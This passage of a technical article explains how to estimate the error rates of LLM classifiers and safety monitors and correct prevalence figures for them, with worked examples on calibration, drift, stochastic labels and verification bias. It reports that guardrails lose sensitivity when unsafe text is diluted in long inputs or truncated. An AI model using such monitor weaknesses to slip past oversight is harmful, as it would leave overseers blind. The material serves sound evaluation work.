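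OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers. It calls the figures its best current estimates and says they may change materially as its definitions and methods develop. It did not publish sensitivity, specificity or confidence intervals with them.

The correction formula shows how much those missing figures matter. Suppose the 0.15% is the share of users flagged, before any correction for the system's errors, and the system finds 80% of true cases. The true share would then be 0.19% at 100% specificity, 0.13% at 99.95% and 0.06% at 99.9%. With about 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in mid-2025, the highest and lowest estimates differ by almost 900,000 people. If the system wrongly flagged more than about 0.15% of users, false alarms alone would exceed the published figure. OpenAI's system must therefore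 be much more specific than McBain and colleagues' classifier, unless OpenAI had already corrected the estimate for false alarms.

### How one point of specificity can create a finding

Suppose a monitor flags 6% of conversations for emotional dependence, and its developer measured a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%. Correcting for those error rates gives an estimated true share of (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.87 − 0.05), or 1.2%. If specificity is really 94%, false positives alone could account for every flag, and the corrected share is zero. In a million conversations, the developer would have reported about 12,000 cases when the data gave no evidence of any.

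An error in sensitivity has much less effect. The table shows the corrected share when the monitor flags 6% of conversations:

| | Sensitivity 77% | Sensitivity 87% | Sensitivity 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity 94% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Specificity 95% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Specificity 96% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 2.2% |

When the behaviour is rare, each percentage point of error in specificity moves the estimate by about 1/J points, or 1.2 points here. The shift is nearly the same however rare the behaviour is, so it can easily be larger than the true share.

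Selection alone can produce an error of this size. Suppose a developer compares 20 configurations on 300 non-cases and keeps the one with the fewest false alarms. If all 20 have a true specificity of 94% and their scores have a correlation of 0.7, the formula for selection optimism gives an expected excess of 1.4 points, so the winner would appear to have a specificity of about 95.4%. The developer would then correct for too few false alarms and count the rest as cases. The 1.4-point excess would hardly change a reader's opinion of the classifier, but it can account for an entire prevalence estimate.

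Measuring specificity on a held-out set removes this bias but leaves a margin of error. In McBain and colleagues' sample of about 330 non-cases, the 95% interval for specificity runs from roughly 92% to 97%. Their published interval for the share of conversations flagged is 4.84% to 4.95%. They state that this interval reflects sampling uncertainty, which is very small with 620,699 conversations. It does not cover the much larger uncertainty about the classifier's mistakes.

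### Intervals that include the calibration labels

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for the corrected share that covers both kinds of uncertainty. They call the human-labelled examples used to estimate sensitivity and specificity the calibration set. If the classifier labels n conversations and the calibration set contains m₁ cases and m₀ non-cases, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

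[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Here Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. The first term comes from uncertainty in the flagged share, and the other two come from uncertainty in specificity and sensitivity. A basic 95% interval is the corrected share plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary successes and failures to the counts, shift the centre slightly and cut the interval off at 0 and 1. These changes make the interval more reliable for small calibration sets.

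Suppose the monitor that flags 6% of conversations has labelled 100,000 of them, and its error rates were estimated from 39 cases and 331 non-cases, about the numbers in McBain and colleagues' sample. The interval around the corrected share of 1.2% runs from 0% to about 4%. Estimating the false-positive rate from so few non-cases accounts for 99% of the variance, so running the monitor on a million more conversations would barely narrow the interval.

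In simulations of a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, Lee and colleagues' interval contained the true share close to 95% of the time. The usual interval around the uncorrected share almost never contained it, except at a few values where false positives and false negatives cancelled out.

*Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation*, from the job-search company Indeed, describes an LLM classifier that flagged 56.4% of about 4,000 records from the company's job-matching system. An interval that reflected only the number of records would run from about 55% to 58%. After people had checked about 100 records, Indeed estimated the classifier's sensitivity at 73.5% and its specificity at 77.8%. The corrected share was 66.6%, with an interval from 47.9% to 85.3%. The correction raised the estimate because the behaviour was common.

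Lee and colleagues also calculate how to divide a fixed number of calibration labels between cases and non-cases. When both error rates are low, the best ratio of non-cases to cases is about (1/f − 1) × √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)]. For the monitor that flags 6% of conversations, this ratio is nearly ten to one. A balanced calibration set would use far too many labels to measure sensitivity, which has little influence on the estimate.

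When the behaviour is rare, a developer may do better to ignore the classifier and have people label a random sample of conversations. Lee and colleagues compare the two approaches using the same number of human labels, assuming the classifier can label unlimited conversations. If sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, the classifier's corrected estimate is more precise only when the true share is between about 6% and 94%. If both are 99%, the range is 1% to 99%. As a rough rule, the corrected estimate is more precise than the human sample only if the behaviour is more common than the classifier's false alarms.

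In the running example, the thing being detected is rare. People would need to label about 1,900 random conversations to estimate a true share of 1.2% to within half a percentage point. Correcting the classifier's estimate for its errors would require more than 10,000 labelled non-cases for the same precision. Lee and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

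### When one calibration serves several groups

The correction assumes that the classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity on the calibration set as on the data being corrected. If it does, the calibration set can have a very different base rate. This helps when the behaviour is rare, because a developer can collect true cases wherever they are easiest to find. The developer can also reuse the calibration set after the base rate changes.

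Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go wrong when researchers use one calibration set to compare several models. The arithmetic explains why. If groups A and B have flagged shares f_A and f_B, and the developer uses the same error rates for both, the difference between the corrected shares is

(f_A − f_B) / J

The specificity terms in the numerators cancel, so the correction divides the raw difference by J. Since J is less than 1, this makes the difference larger, but it doesn't fix a wrong sign.

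Fiedler tested this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much better at grading Qwen's answers, with a J of 0.38 compared with 0.09 for Gemma's. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead:

| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
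| True difference | 4.8 | |
| Judge's raw labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with one shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate calibrations | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |

The shared correction more than doubled the size of a result that was already wrong, and its interval firmly excluded the true value. Dividing −12.7 by Qwen's J of 0.38 gives almost exactly the corrected result. Separate calibrations removed the false confidence, but Gemma's J was so close to zero that the estimate became useless.

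Fiedler recommends publishing each model's J with a confidence interval, along with the difference between the two values. A large difference is a strong warning against a shared calibration, but a small difference does not make one safe. On maths questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, and the two models' true accuracy was practically the same. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

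The same problem arises when a company compares languages, age groups or months. Suppose emotional dependence occurs in 1% of both English and Portuguese conversations, and the monitor has a sensitivity of 87% in both languages. If its specificity is 95% in English and 94% in Portuguese, it flags 5.8% of English conversations and 6.8% of Portuguese ones. If the company then corrects both figures using the English error rates, dependence appears more than twice as common in Portuguese (2.2%) as in English (1.0%).

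Classification errors also affect trends. In the four-country study, the share of conversations labelled Expressing rose from a few percent to a fifth or more over three years. If the model's error rates had stayed constant, this rise could only have come from a real increase, and the true increase would have been larger than the measured one. But the error rates probably changed. The rounded validation figures imply that the model wrongly applied the label to at least 7% of other conversations in the hand-labelled sample. At that rate, the labelled share could not have started at only a few percent, so false alarms must have been rarer in the early years.

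Some of the rise may therefore be false alarms. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that many of the wrongly labelled conversations combined a personal disclosure with a request for information or help. If users wrote more of these requests, the flagged share would rise even if the share of truly expressive conversations did not. They also found that the Expressing share rose by 13.7 points between the same users' first three active months and their last three. A change in who uses ChatGPT is thus an unlikely explanation, but a change in the classifier's mistakes could still be one.

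Developers can sometimes detect a change in a classifier's error rates without new labels, because the share of conversations it flags should not fall below its false-alarm rate. In the validation set, Huang and colleagues' judge wrongly flagged 44% of the sessions in which clinicians had found no failure to address a risk. On 20 sessions with the trained chatbot, it flagged only 10% for that failure. Its false-alarm rate on those sessions must have been much lower than 44%, so correcting the 10% with the validation figures would be meaningless.

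### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids the assumption that error rates carry over, but it needs people to label a random sample of the same traffic. It starts with the share that the classifier flags in all conversations and adds the average error found in the labelled sample:

estimated share = flagged share in all traffic + (true share in sample − flagged share in sample)

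Suppose a monitor flags 6.0% of all conversations. In a random sample of 1,000, people find 12 true cases and the monitor flags 63. The estimated rate of true cases is 6.0% + (1.2% − 6.3%), or 0.9%.

The sample has to be random because the size of the average error depends on the base rate. On a set with equal numbers of cases and non-cases, a monitor with 87% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 46% of items, 4 points below the true 50%. Adding those 4 points to the 6% flagged in traffic would give an estimate of 10%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 1.2% with the same balanced set. Lee and colleagues prefer it because it remains unbiased when only the base rate differs between the calibration set and the traffic.

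For rare behaviours, the basic version of prediction-powered inference has another weakness. The classifier's false alarms add so much noise that the estimate can be worse than the human labels alone. In the example, its variance is about four times as high. A refinement called PPI++ addresses this by giving the classifier only as much weight as it deserves:

estimated share = true share in sample + λ × (flagged share in all traffic − flagged share in sample)

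The method chooses λ to minimize the variance. With a weak classifier, λ is close to zero and the estimate is nearly the same as the human one. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed close to its intended 95% coverage even when the judge was poor. On the biology questions, it correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead. It estimated 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

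The classifier's contribution depends mainly on its specificity. At a true share of 1.2%, with 87% sensitivity and 95% specificity, λ is about 0.18 and the classifier's labels reduce the variance by 14%. Increasing the human sample from 1,000 to 1,170 conversations would have about the same effect. With 99.9% specificity, the classifier's labels would reduce the variance as much as almost 4,000 additional human labels.

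## What else differs between labelled examples and live conversations?

The Rogan–Gladen correction relies on the classifier having the same sensitivity and specificity on live traffic as on the labelled set. These often differ, even when the developer chose the classifier fairly and tested it on a held-out set, because both figures are averages over many kinds of conversation, and the mix can be different in live traffic.

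Suppose a monitor detects 90% of explicit statements of suicidal intent and 40% of indirect ones. If 80% of the true cases in the labelled set are explicit, its sensitivity on that set is 80%. If only 30% of the true cases in live conversations are explicit, its sensitivity in use is 55%, even though it detects each kind of statement at the same rate in both settings.

Specificity depends on the mix of non-cases in the same way. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 20% of lookalikes, such as song lyrics and crime fiction, and 0.5% of other harmless conversations. If half the non-cases in the labelled set are lookalikes, specificity is about 90%. If lookalikes are 1% of harmless live traffic, it is above 99%. Deliberately collecting difficult non-cases can therefore make specificity look too low, and using only small talk makes it look too high.

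Classifiers often perform differently on different kinds of content. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tests guardrails, which are classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs, and reports that their performance varies substantially between risk categories. On a balanced set of safe and unsafe content, their precision was also much higher than their recall, so they missed many unsafe items.

### Clear test cases and ambiguous live ones

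People who write test conversations know which label they are illustrating, so they tend to include the signs mentioned in the label's definition. Real users may hint at their intentions, joke about them or change the subject. Sensitivity is therefore usually lower in use than on the test set. Specificity can be higher or lower, depending on how many negative examples in the test set resemble positive ones.

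In a competition on classifying records of a model's work as safe or unsafe, a fine-tuned language model called XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.834 on validation examples but 0.448 on a test set from a different distribution (*Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, 2026). The entrants concluded that validation on familiar data favours classifiers that rely on features specific to that data.

This differs from selection optimism. The 0.834 could be a fair estimate for new examples of the same kind, and a held-out set from the same source might well have given a similar figure. Image classifiers likewise lost accuracy on newly collected images for reasons other than reuse of the test set.

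The entrants did better by asking a prompted model whether the user's query was harmful and searching the record for a refusal. This method scored 0.640 on the test set, and adding more model verdicts raised the score to 0.660. But it relies on the query or a refusal to indicate whether a record is safe, so it can fail when the harm appears only in the work.

### Why the best judge on one benchmark may not be the best on another

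Changing the examples can also change which classifier is best. Norman and colleagues compared 21 LLM judges and report that rankings shifted by up to 14 positions between benchmarks. Their detailed results show one shift of 15 positions, with Llama 3.3 70B ranking 5th on MT-Bench, which is based on human preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers.

Ranks exaggerate some of these differences. All 21 judges had a kappa between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, so a difference of a few hundredths could move a judge past ten others, and Llama's 5th place is weak evidence of its quality. On JudgeBench, kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, and Llama's 0.28 was clearly poor. A developer who chose Llama for its MT-Bench rank would have had a poor judge for checking factual answers.

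Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed near the top on all three benchmarks, so some judges' rankings do carry over. Norman and colleagues recommend testing on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. This is useful, but neither benchmark resembles a user's conversation about self-harm, and a good rank on both doesn't show how well a monitor for suicidal intent will perform.

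### Short excerpts and long conversations

Developers often label single messages or short excerpts because people can read them quickly. A live monitor may have to find one worrying message in a conversation of thousands of words.

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, measured how length affects 15 guardrails, counting the strict and loose settings of two models separately. They inserted short texts with known safe or unsafe labels into neutral passages from Wikipedia. The guardrail had to give the same verdict as it would on the short text alone. Averaged over the 15 guardrails, the results were:

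| Total length in words | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe texts flagged (sensitivity) | 73% | 61% | 44% | 31% | 23% |
| Safe texts left unflagged (specificity) | 87% | 87% | 86% | 87% | 88% |

Sensitivity fell by 50 points while specificity barely changed. A developer who watched only for false alarms would not have noticed the problem.

To find the cause, Chen and colleagues filled the whole input with copies of the unsafe text. Sensitivity then fell by only 18 points between the shortest and longest inputs, compared with 51 points in the matching test with neutral filler. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, meaning that the unsafe text made up a smaller share of the input. In six guardrails whose internals they examined, attention to the unsafe text fell as the filler grew, and the output shifted away from the label "unsafe" accordingly.

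The loss varied greatly among guardrails. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B lost only 15 points, while ShieldGemma-9B flagged nothing at the two longest lengths. Most of the guardrails were small specialized models, so a large general model with a good prompt may do better. Wikipedia text is an artificial background for a chat, so a developer should repeat the test with harmless conversations from the monitor's own traffic.

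One remedy is to split a long conversation into chunks and check each separately. This improved the six guardrails' average performance by 22%. But false alarms accumulate across a conversation's chunks, as they do across a user's conversations.

Cutting a conversation to a fixed length is riskier. When Chen and colleagues kept only the unsafe text, sensitivity rose from 48% to 70%, but it fell to 24% when they kept an equally short random part of the filler. Microsoft's *Technical approach for classifying human-AI interactions at scale*, which describes a system that labels Bing Chat conversations, warns that truncation can remove the most important part of a long conversation.

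These tests cover only cases in which one passage is enough to justify the label. Emotional dependence may be visible only over many turns. Saying good night to a chatbot is not unusual, but it may suggest dependence if the user has also cancelled three meetings with friends to keep talking. Context can also show that an alarming message is harmless, for example if the user said twenty turns earlier that they were writing a novel. A classifier that sees a conversation only in pieces can therefore miss cases and raise false alarms that a reader of the whole conversation would avoid.

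Developers can measure some effects of context without new human labels. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) describes a test in which a guardrail judges the same harmful query with and without documents retrieved to help answer it. The test counts how often the verdict changes. Because every query is harmful, each change from "unsafe" to "safe" is a missed case. Developers could test a monitor the same way by adding harmless turns to conversations whose labels people have already agreed on.

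### New languages, regions and user groups

A monitor that works well in English may miss distress expressed through an unfamiliar idiom in another language, which lowers sensitivity, or take a harmless idiom literally, which lowers specificity. The same can happen between groups who share a language. A teenager who writes "I'm dead" after a joke means that it was funny, but a classifier tested on adults' messages might not recognize this. Norman and colleagues tested judges only on English text and warn against extending their findings to other languages.

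Regional differences can also be built into the label. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, built a safety layer that checks mental-health chatbots' replies against rules finalized by two clinicians. One rule requires replies to users in crisis to contain 988 or 911, the crisis and emergency numbers that the clinicians deliberately chose for the United States. If a company used the rule in Britain, a reply that gave the Samaritans' phone number instead would count as a violation, so specificity would fall even if the language model read every reply correctly.

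An overall figure can hide such problems when the affected group is small. If sensitivity is 40% for the 5% of users who write in one language and 80% for everyone else, overall sensitivity is still 78%, assuming true cases are equally common in both groups. The developer has to label enough true cases in each important language or region to see the difference.

People who know that a monitor exists may also change how they write, so using the monitor can change its error rates.

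### When the chatbot changes

Many classifiers read a chatbot's replies, and providers often replace the chatbot. A newer chatbot may make fewer obvious mistakes and phrase the remaining ones more convincingly. A classifier tested on the old chatbot's mistakes may miss a larger share of the new one's, which lowers sensitivity. Specificity can also change if the new chatbot writes longer or more cautious replies.

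Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested this with mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions that have known answers. They trained judges to pick the correct answer from pairs written by weaker, mostly older models, then gave them pairs from stronger models. On the mathematics problems, every judge was less accurate on the stronger models' answers, across three base models and three training methods.

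Part of this drop could arise because a strong model's wrong answers are harder to spot. But judges trained on the stronger models' answers did better on them, so the outdated training data also contributed. Singh and colleagues found a smaller problem in the other direction, since judges trained on newer answers did fairly well on older ones. All the judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training. The study covers only fine-tuned judges. A prompted judge has no such training data, but its developer may have tuned the prompt to the old chatbot's typical mistakes.

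*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, the risk prediction study described earlier, is a good example of rechecking a judge after such a change. Its researchers evaluated six models in August 2026 and added five newer ones in September, keeping the same judge, Claude Opus 4.8, and the same scoring instructions. Before seeing the judge's labels for the new models, they selected 105 responses covering every model, prompt type and subject area, and one researcher labelled these by hand. They also checked 45 responses chosen because they were unusual or hard to score. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced Sonnet 5 in the study, they checked another 21.

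The judge remained reliable on the main measure, whether the model's code estimated the right quantity. It agreed with the researcher on 104 of the 105 responses. Results for two other measures were less reassuring:

| | Older models | Newer models, main sample |
|---|---|---|
| Response acknowledges the problem: raw agreement | 93% | 90% |
| Response acknowledges the problem: kappa | 0.81 to 0.89 | 0.53 |
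| Type of claim the response makes: raw agreement | 96% | 88% |
| Type of claim the response makes: kappa | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.76 |

The researchers attribute the low kappa in the second row to imbalanced labels, since the newer models acknowledged the problem in nearly all their responses. The imbalance explains most of the drop but doesn't show that the judge was still accurate on the rarer label. The published counts and kappa imply that the researcher found 11 to 13 responses without an acknowledgement, and that the judge agreed on only 7 of them. By the same calculation, the judge agreed on roughly 90% of such responses from the older Claude models on child welfare. A dozen responses are too few for a firm conclusion, but the judge may well have become worse at noticing a missing acknowledgement.

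The effect of imbalance on kappa can't explain the change in the third row, because raw agreement also fell by 8 points. Raw agreement was only 76% on the 21 responses from Sonnet 5.5. Checking the judge only on the main measure would have missed this.

### When the classifier changes

A provider can update a hosted model without changing its name, and Norman and colleagues note that this sometimes happens without notice. They ran all their tests within five weeks, so their results don't show how much judges drift. Even an announced upgrade can raise or lower sensitivity and specificity. A more capable model may interpret indirect statements better, but it may also apply an instruction such as "flag possible risk" more broadly.

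Microsoft faced this problem repeatedly because its system labels hundreds of millions of conversations each week by topic, user expertise and satisfaction. Before switching to a new model, its engineers run it on a small representative sample and compare the distribution of labels with a known baseline. If the two are close, they test the model on more conversations. If not, they adjust the prompt and compare again. They recognize that a shift can also mean the new model is more accurate.

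The comparison needs no human labels, so a developer can repeat it often. It can reveal a sudden change, but models with similar distributions can still differ in accuracy. For example, if 100 of 10,000 conversations are true cases, the old model might find 80 of them and raise 500 false alarms, while the new one finds 50 and raises 530. Both flag 580 conversations, so the distributions are identical even though sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 50%. Adjusting the prompt until the distribution matches the baseline can also bring back the old model's mistakes.

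It's better to compare the two models' labels conversation by conversation and have people label a sample of the disagreements. In the example, at least 30 conversations would have lost their flag and at least 30 others would have gained one. Reviewers checking a sample of these would see that the new model was missing more true cases.

The way a developer runs the model also affects its labels. Microsoft tried putting ten conversations into one prompt to save money. When it repeated the same prompt, 15 to 20% of the topic labels changed on average. A developer who tests a classifier on one conversation at a time and then runs it in batches has not tested it the way it is used. Microsoft warns that combining several labelling tasks in one prompt, or compressing the text, can also reduce accuracy.

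### When the definition changes

Developers revise definitions as they find cases the old wording did not settle. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, one example exposed disagreement about whether self-harm included self-injury without suicidal intent, and a clinician settled the question in writing.

A narrower definition should generally lead the classifier to flag fewer examples. Sensitivity then falls and specificity rises when both are measured against unchanged reference labels. But if the concept has changed, some of the old reference labels are wrong, and people must relabel those examples before either figure is meaningful.

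Lyu and colleagues' safety layer shows how hard it is to predict the effect. A language model answers questions about each conversation, such as whether the user shows acute distress, and fixed rules turn the answers into a decision. A revision narrowed the definition of acute distress, among other changes. As expected, the crisis signal's sensitivity against clinicians' labels on 94 messages fell from 94.4% to 83.3%, a difference of only two of 18 cases, and its specificity rose from 27.6% to 60.5%.

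On 500 new prompts, however, the share of replies the system blocked rose from 6% to 16%. The prompts were health questions that sounded risky but that most of a group of safety models had judged harmless, so many of the extra blocks were probably unnecessary.

Lyu and colleagues had stored the model's answers, so they could trace most of the increase to the rewording of the questions. Applying the new rules to the old answers changed only one of the 500 decisions. Applying the old rules to the new answers produced 74 blocks, compared with 30 before the revision and 80 after it. In 56 conversations, the new wording led the model to answer outside the permitted format, which left acute distress undecided. The system treats undecided signs of crisis as present, so it blocked all 56.

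On the 94 labelled messages alone, the revision would have appeared to reduce false alarms. A developer who changes a definition should also run the old and new versions on recent, unselected conversations and look at what changed.

### Different labels for the same conversation

A classifier may give the same conversation different labels on different runs, even with the same model, prompt and definition. Language models generate each word partly at random unless the temperature is set to zero.

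Lyu and colleagues also tested an LLM judge, built on Llama 3.3 70B, that applied the clinicians' rules directly. They ran it three times on 294 conversations at a temperature of 0.7, using different random seeds. Its final decision changed between runs on 30 conversations (10.2%). The output of the safety layer, which uses the same model to answer its questions, changed on 12.6%. When the judge always chose the most likely next word, its decisions were identical in all three runs.

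The share of conversations whose decision changed at least once, here 10.2%, depends on the number of runs. If two of the three runs agreed and the third differed in each of those conversations, two runs chosen at random would differ on about 7% of all conversations. With ten runs, the share that changed at least once would probably exceed 10.2%. Developers should therefore report the number of runs and the temperature with the result.

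Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In their own tests at temperature 0, average repeatability (where 1 is perfect) was 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on the harder JudgeBench.

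Instability doesn't necessarily bias an estimate of average error rates, since labels that are right or wrong by chance can balance out over many conversations. It matters more for individuals, because whether a user sees a crisis line may depend on chance. It also adds false alarms when a monitor checks a conversation after every message and acts on any flag, because each check is another opportunity for a random flag.

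Many developers run a classifier several times and take the majority label. Suppose that on 90 of 100 conversations a classifier always gives the same label, which is right on 85 and wrong on 5. On the other 10, each run is right with a probability of 70%:

| | Expected correct labels out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One run | 92.0 |
| Majority of three runs | 92.8 |
| Majority of very many runs | 95.0 |

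Voting can't correct the 5 stable mistakes, and it can make unstable mistakes more frequent. If each run is right only 40% of the time on some conversation, the majority of three runs is right 35% of the time, because voting favours whichever label the model gives most often.

The judge in Lyu and colleagues' study made a stable mistake. Of 65 replies that already contained 988 or 911, it marked 55 as lacking a crisis resource. When it was set to always choose the most likely word, it made the same errors on every run, so a majority vote would have given the same result. Letting it write out its reasoning reduced these errors only from 55 to 54.

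Yet when Lyu and colleagues asked the same model only whether the reply contained a recognized resource, it answered yes for 54 of the 55. The model could find the phone number but did not apply the rule correctly. A text search for the two numbers, which the safety layer uses, avoids this mistake. Repeating the judge's original prompt would only have made the wrong label look more certain.

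## How can accuracy in use be measured?

To find out how much these differences matter for a particular monitor, a developer needs people to label some of the conversations it reads. The procedure is:

1. Freeze the configuration and record the model version, prompt, threshold and number of runs.
2. Draw conversations at random from everything the monitor read in a fixed period, including conversations it didn't flag. Flagged conversations can have a higher chance of selection than unflagged ones, as long as the developer knows both chances.
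3. Mix the selected conversations together and have people label them without seeing the monitor's output.
4. Weight each conversation by one divided by its chance of selection, so that the sample represents the traffic.
5. Calculate sensitivity, specificity and precision from the weighted counts, with confidence intervals.
6. Repeat this on a schedule, and after every change to the model, prompt, threshold, definition or chatbot.

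A live sample measures the monitor's accuracy without selection optimism or distribution shift, but only for the version and period it covers. A developer who rewrites the prompt after reading the sample needs a new sample to measure the new version, as with a held-out set.

The sample should also use the same unit as the monitor's statistics. If the developer publishes a share of users, it should sample users and have people read every conversation each selected user had during the period. A random sample of conversations would come mostly from heavy users.

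### Why reviewing only flagged conversations is not enough

Many companies already have staff who read flagged conversations to decide what to do about them. These reviews measure precision. If the behaviour is known to be rare, they also give a good estimate of specificity, because nearly all conversations are non-cases. For example, 1,000 false alarms in 100,000 conversations mean a specificity of about 99%.

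But the reviews can't measure sensitivity, because reviewers don't read the unflagged conversations, which contain all the missed cases. Suppose two monitors each flag 2,000 conversations and reviewers confirm 1,000 of each monitor's flags. The review results are the same for both monitors, but if the first monitor's traffic contains 1,050 true cases and the second's contains 5,000, their sensitivities are 95% and 20%.

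Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if only patients with a positive result get the definitive test, the study will overestimate sensitivity and underestimate specificity. Researchers often have good reason to test this way because, as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* points out, a definitive test may be too invasive or expensive to give to everyone. Verification bias has also been easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

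A related bias arises when positive and negative results get different definitive tests. In a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later evidence of an embolism. If the test for positives is better than the one for negatives, both sensitivity and specificity will look too high.

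The same would happen if clinicians reviewed the conversations a monitor flagged while a second language model checked the rest. If the second model missed the same indirect statements as the monitor, the developer would count those misses as correct.

### A worked example

Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 conversations and flags 2,000. The developer draws 200 of the flagged conversations and 1,000 of the others. Reviewers find 100 true cases among the flagged conversations and 1 among the unflagged ones. Each reviewed flag represents 10 conversations and each reviewed non-flag represents 98, so the estimates for the whole traffic are:

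| | True case | Non-case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Monitor does not flag | 98 | 97,902 | 98,000 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Estimated sensitivity is 1,000 / 1,098, or 91%, precision is 50%, and specificity is 99%. Without the weights, the estimates would be 100 / 101, or 99%, for sensitivity and 91% for specificity, because flagged conversations make up a sixth of the sample but a fiftieth of the traffic.

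The 91% sensitivity estimate depends heavily on a single conversation, the one missed case the reviewers found. If they had found none, the estimate would be 100%, and if they had found two, it would be 84%. The 95% interval for a rate of 1 in 1,000 is 0.003% to 0.56%, or between 2 and 545 missed cases in the traffic, so sensitivity could be anywhere from about 65% to nearly 100%. The uncertainty in precision (43% to 57%) only moves the estimate between 90% and 92%.

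*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports a similar problem in medical screening. Researchers can correct for verification bias if at least one person with a negative screening result has had the definitive test. But the paper's simulations show that standard corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives.

Reviewers' mistakes also matter much more among the unflagged conversations. If reviewers wrongly labelled 0.5% of the unflagged non-cases as true cases, they would report about 6 missed cases instead of 1, and estimated sensitivity would fall from 91% to 63%. At least one more person should check every apparent miss and a random sample of the remaining conversations.

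### Confidence intervals for small counts

The usual 95% confidence interval, the share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, doesn't work for counts this small. With 1 missed case in 1,000, it extends below zero, and with no missed cases, it has no width. Two other intervals are more reliable.

The Wilson interval contains every true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, where the standard error is the one that this true rate would produce. For an observed share p in n examples, with z = 1.96, its limits are

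[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, uses binomial probabilities directly. Its upper limit is the rate at which the observed count or a lower one would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which the observed count or a higher one would occur that often. The interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of samples, so it is often somewhat wider than necessary.

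| Interval | Missed-case rate, 1 in 1,000 | Sensitivity in the worked example | Sensitivity when a monitor finds 6 of 6 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.10% to 0.30% | 78% to over 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 0.02% to 0.56% | 64% to 98% | 61% to 100% |
| Exact | 0.003% to 0.56% | 65% to 99.7% | 54% to 100% |

If reviewers find no missed cases in n randomly chosen conversations, the rule of three says that the true rate of missed cases is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is because, if the true rate is p, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n.

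In the worked example, if reviewers checked 1,000 unflagged conversations and found no missed cases, the rate of missed cases among unflagged conversations could still be as high as 0.3%, or 294 in the traffic. The developer could then claim only that sensitivity is at least 77%.

### How many conversations people need to label

To estimate sensitivity to within d either way, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

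1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / d²

true cases. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is about 138. In a simple random sample, the number of conversations needed to find that many cases depends on the base rate:

| Base rate | Within 10 points (35 cases) | Within 5 points (138 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 350 | 1,380 |
| 1% | 3,500 | 13,800 |
| 0.15% | about 23,000 | 92,000 |

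At two minutes per conversation, reading 13,800 conversations would take one person 460 hours.

Sampling flagged conversations at a higher rate reduces the number of reviews needed to estimate precision, but does little to improve the estimate of sensitivity. In the worked example, if reviewers checked 10,000 unflagged conversations instead of 1,000 and found 10 missed cases, the interval for sensitivity would narrow to between 85% and 96%. A simple random sample of about 11,400 conversations would give an interval nearly as narrow.

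This also limits what a monthly check can detect. If the number of missed cases in the example doubled, reviewers of 1,000 unflagged conversations would expect to find two instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A monthly sample of this size is enough to track precision. The developer can estimate sensitivity by combining a year's samples, provided the monitor hasn't changed during that time.

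### Choosing conversations by the classifier's score

When a classifier gives a score instead of just a yes or no, a developer can use the score to choose which conversations people read. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a method that groups a model's outputs by the model's reported confidence, samples at random within each group, and weights each group's result by the group's size. The estimate is valid even if the confidence scores are poor, because the scores only determine the groups.

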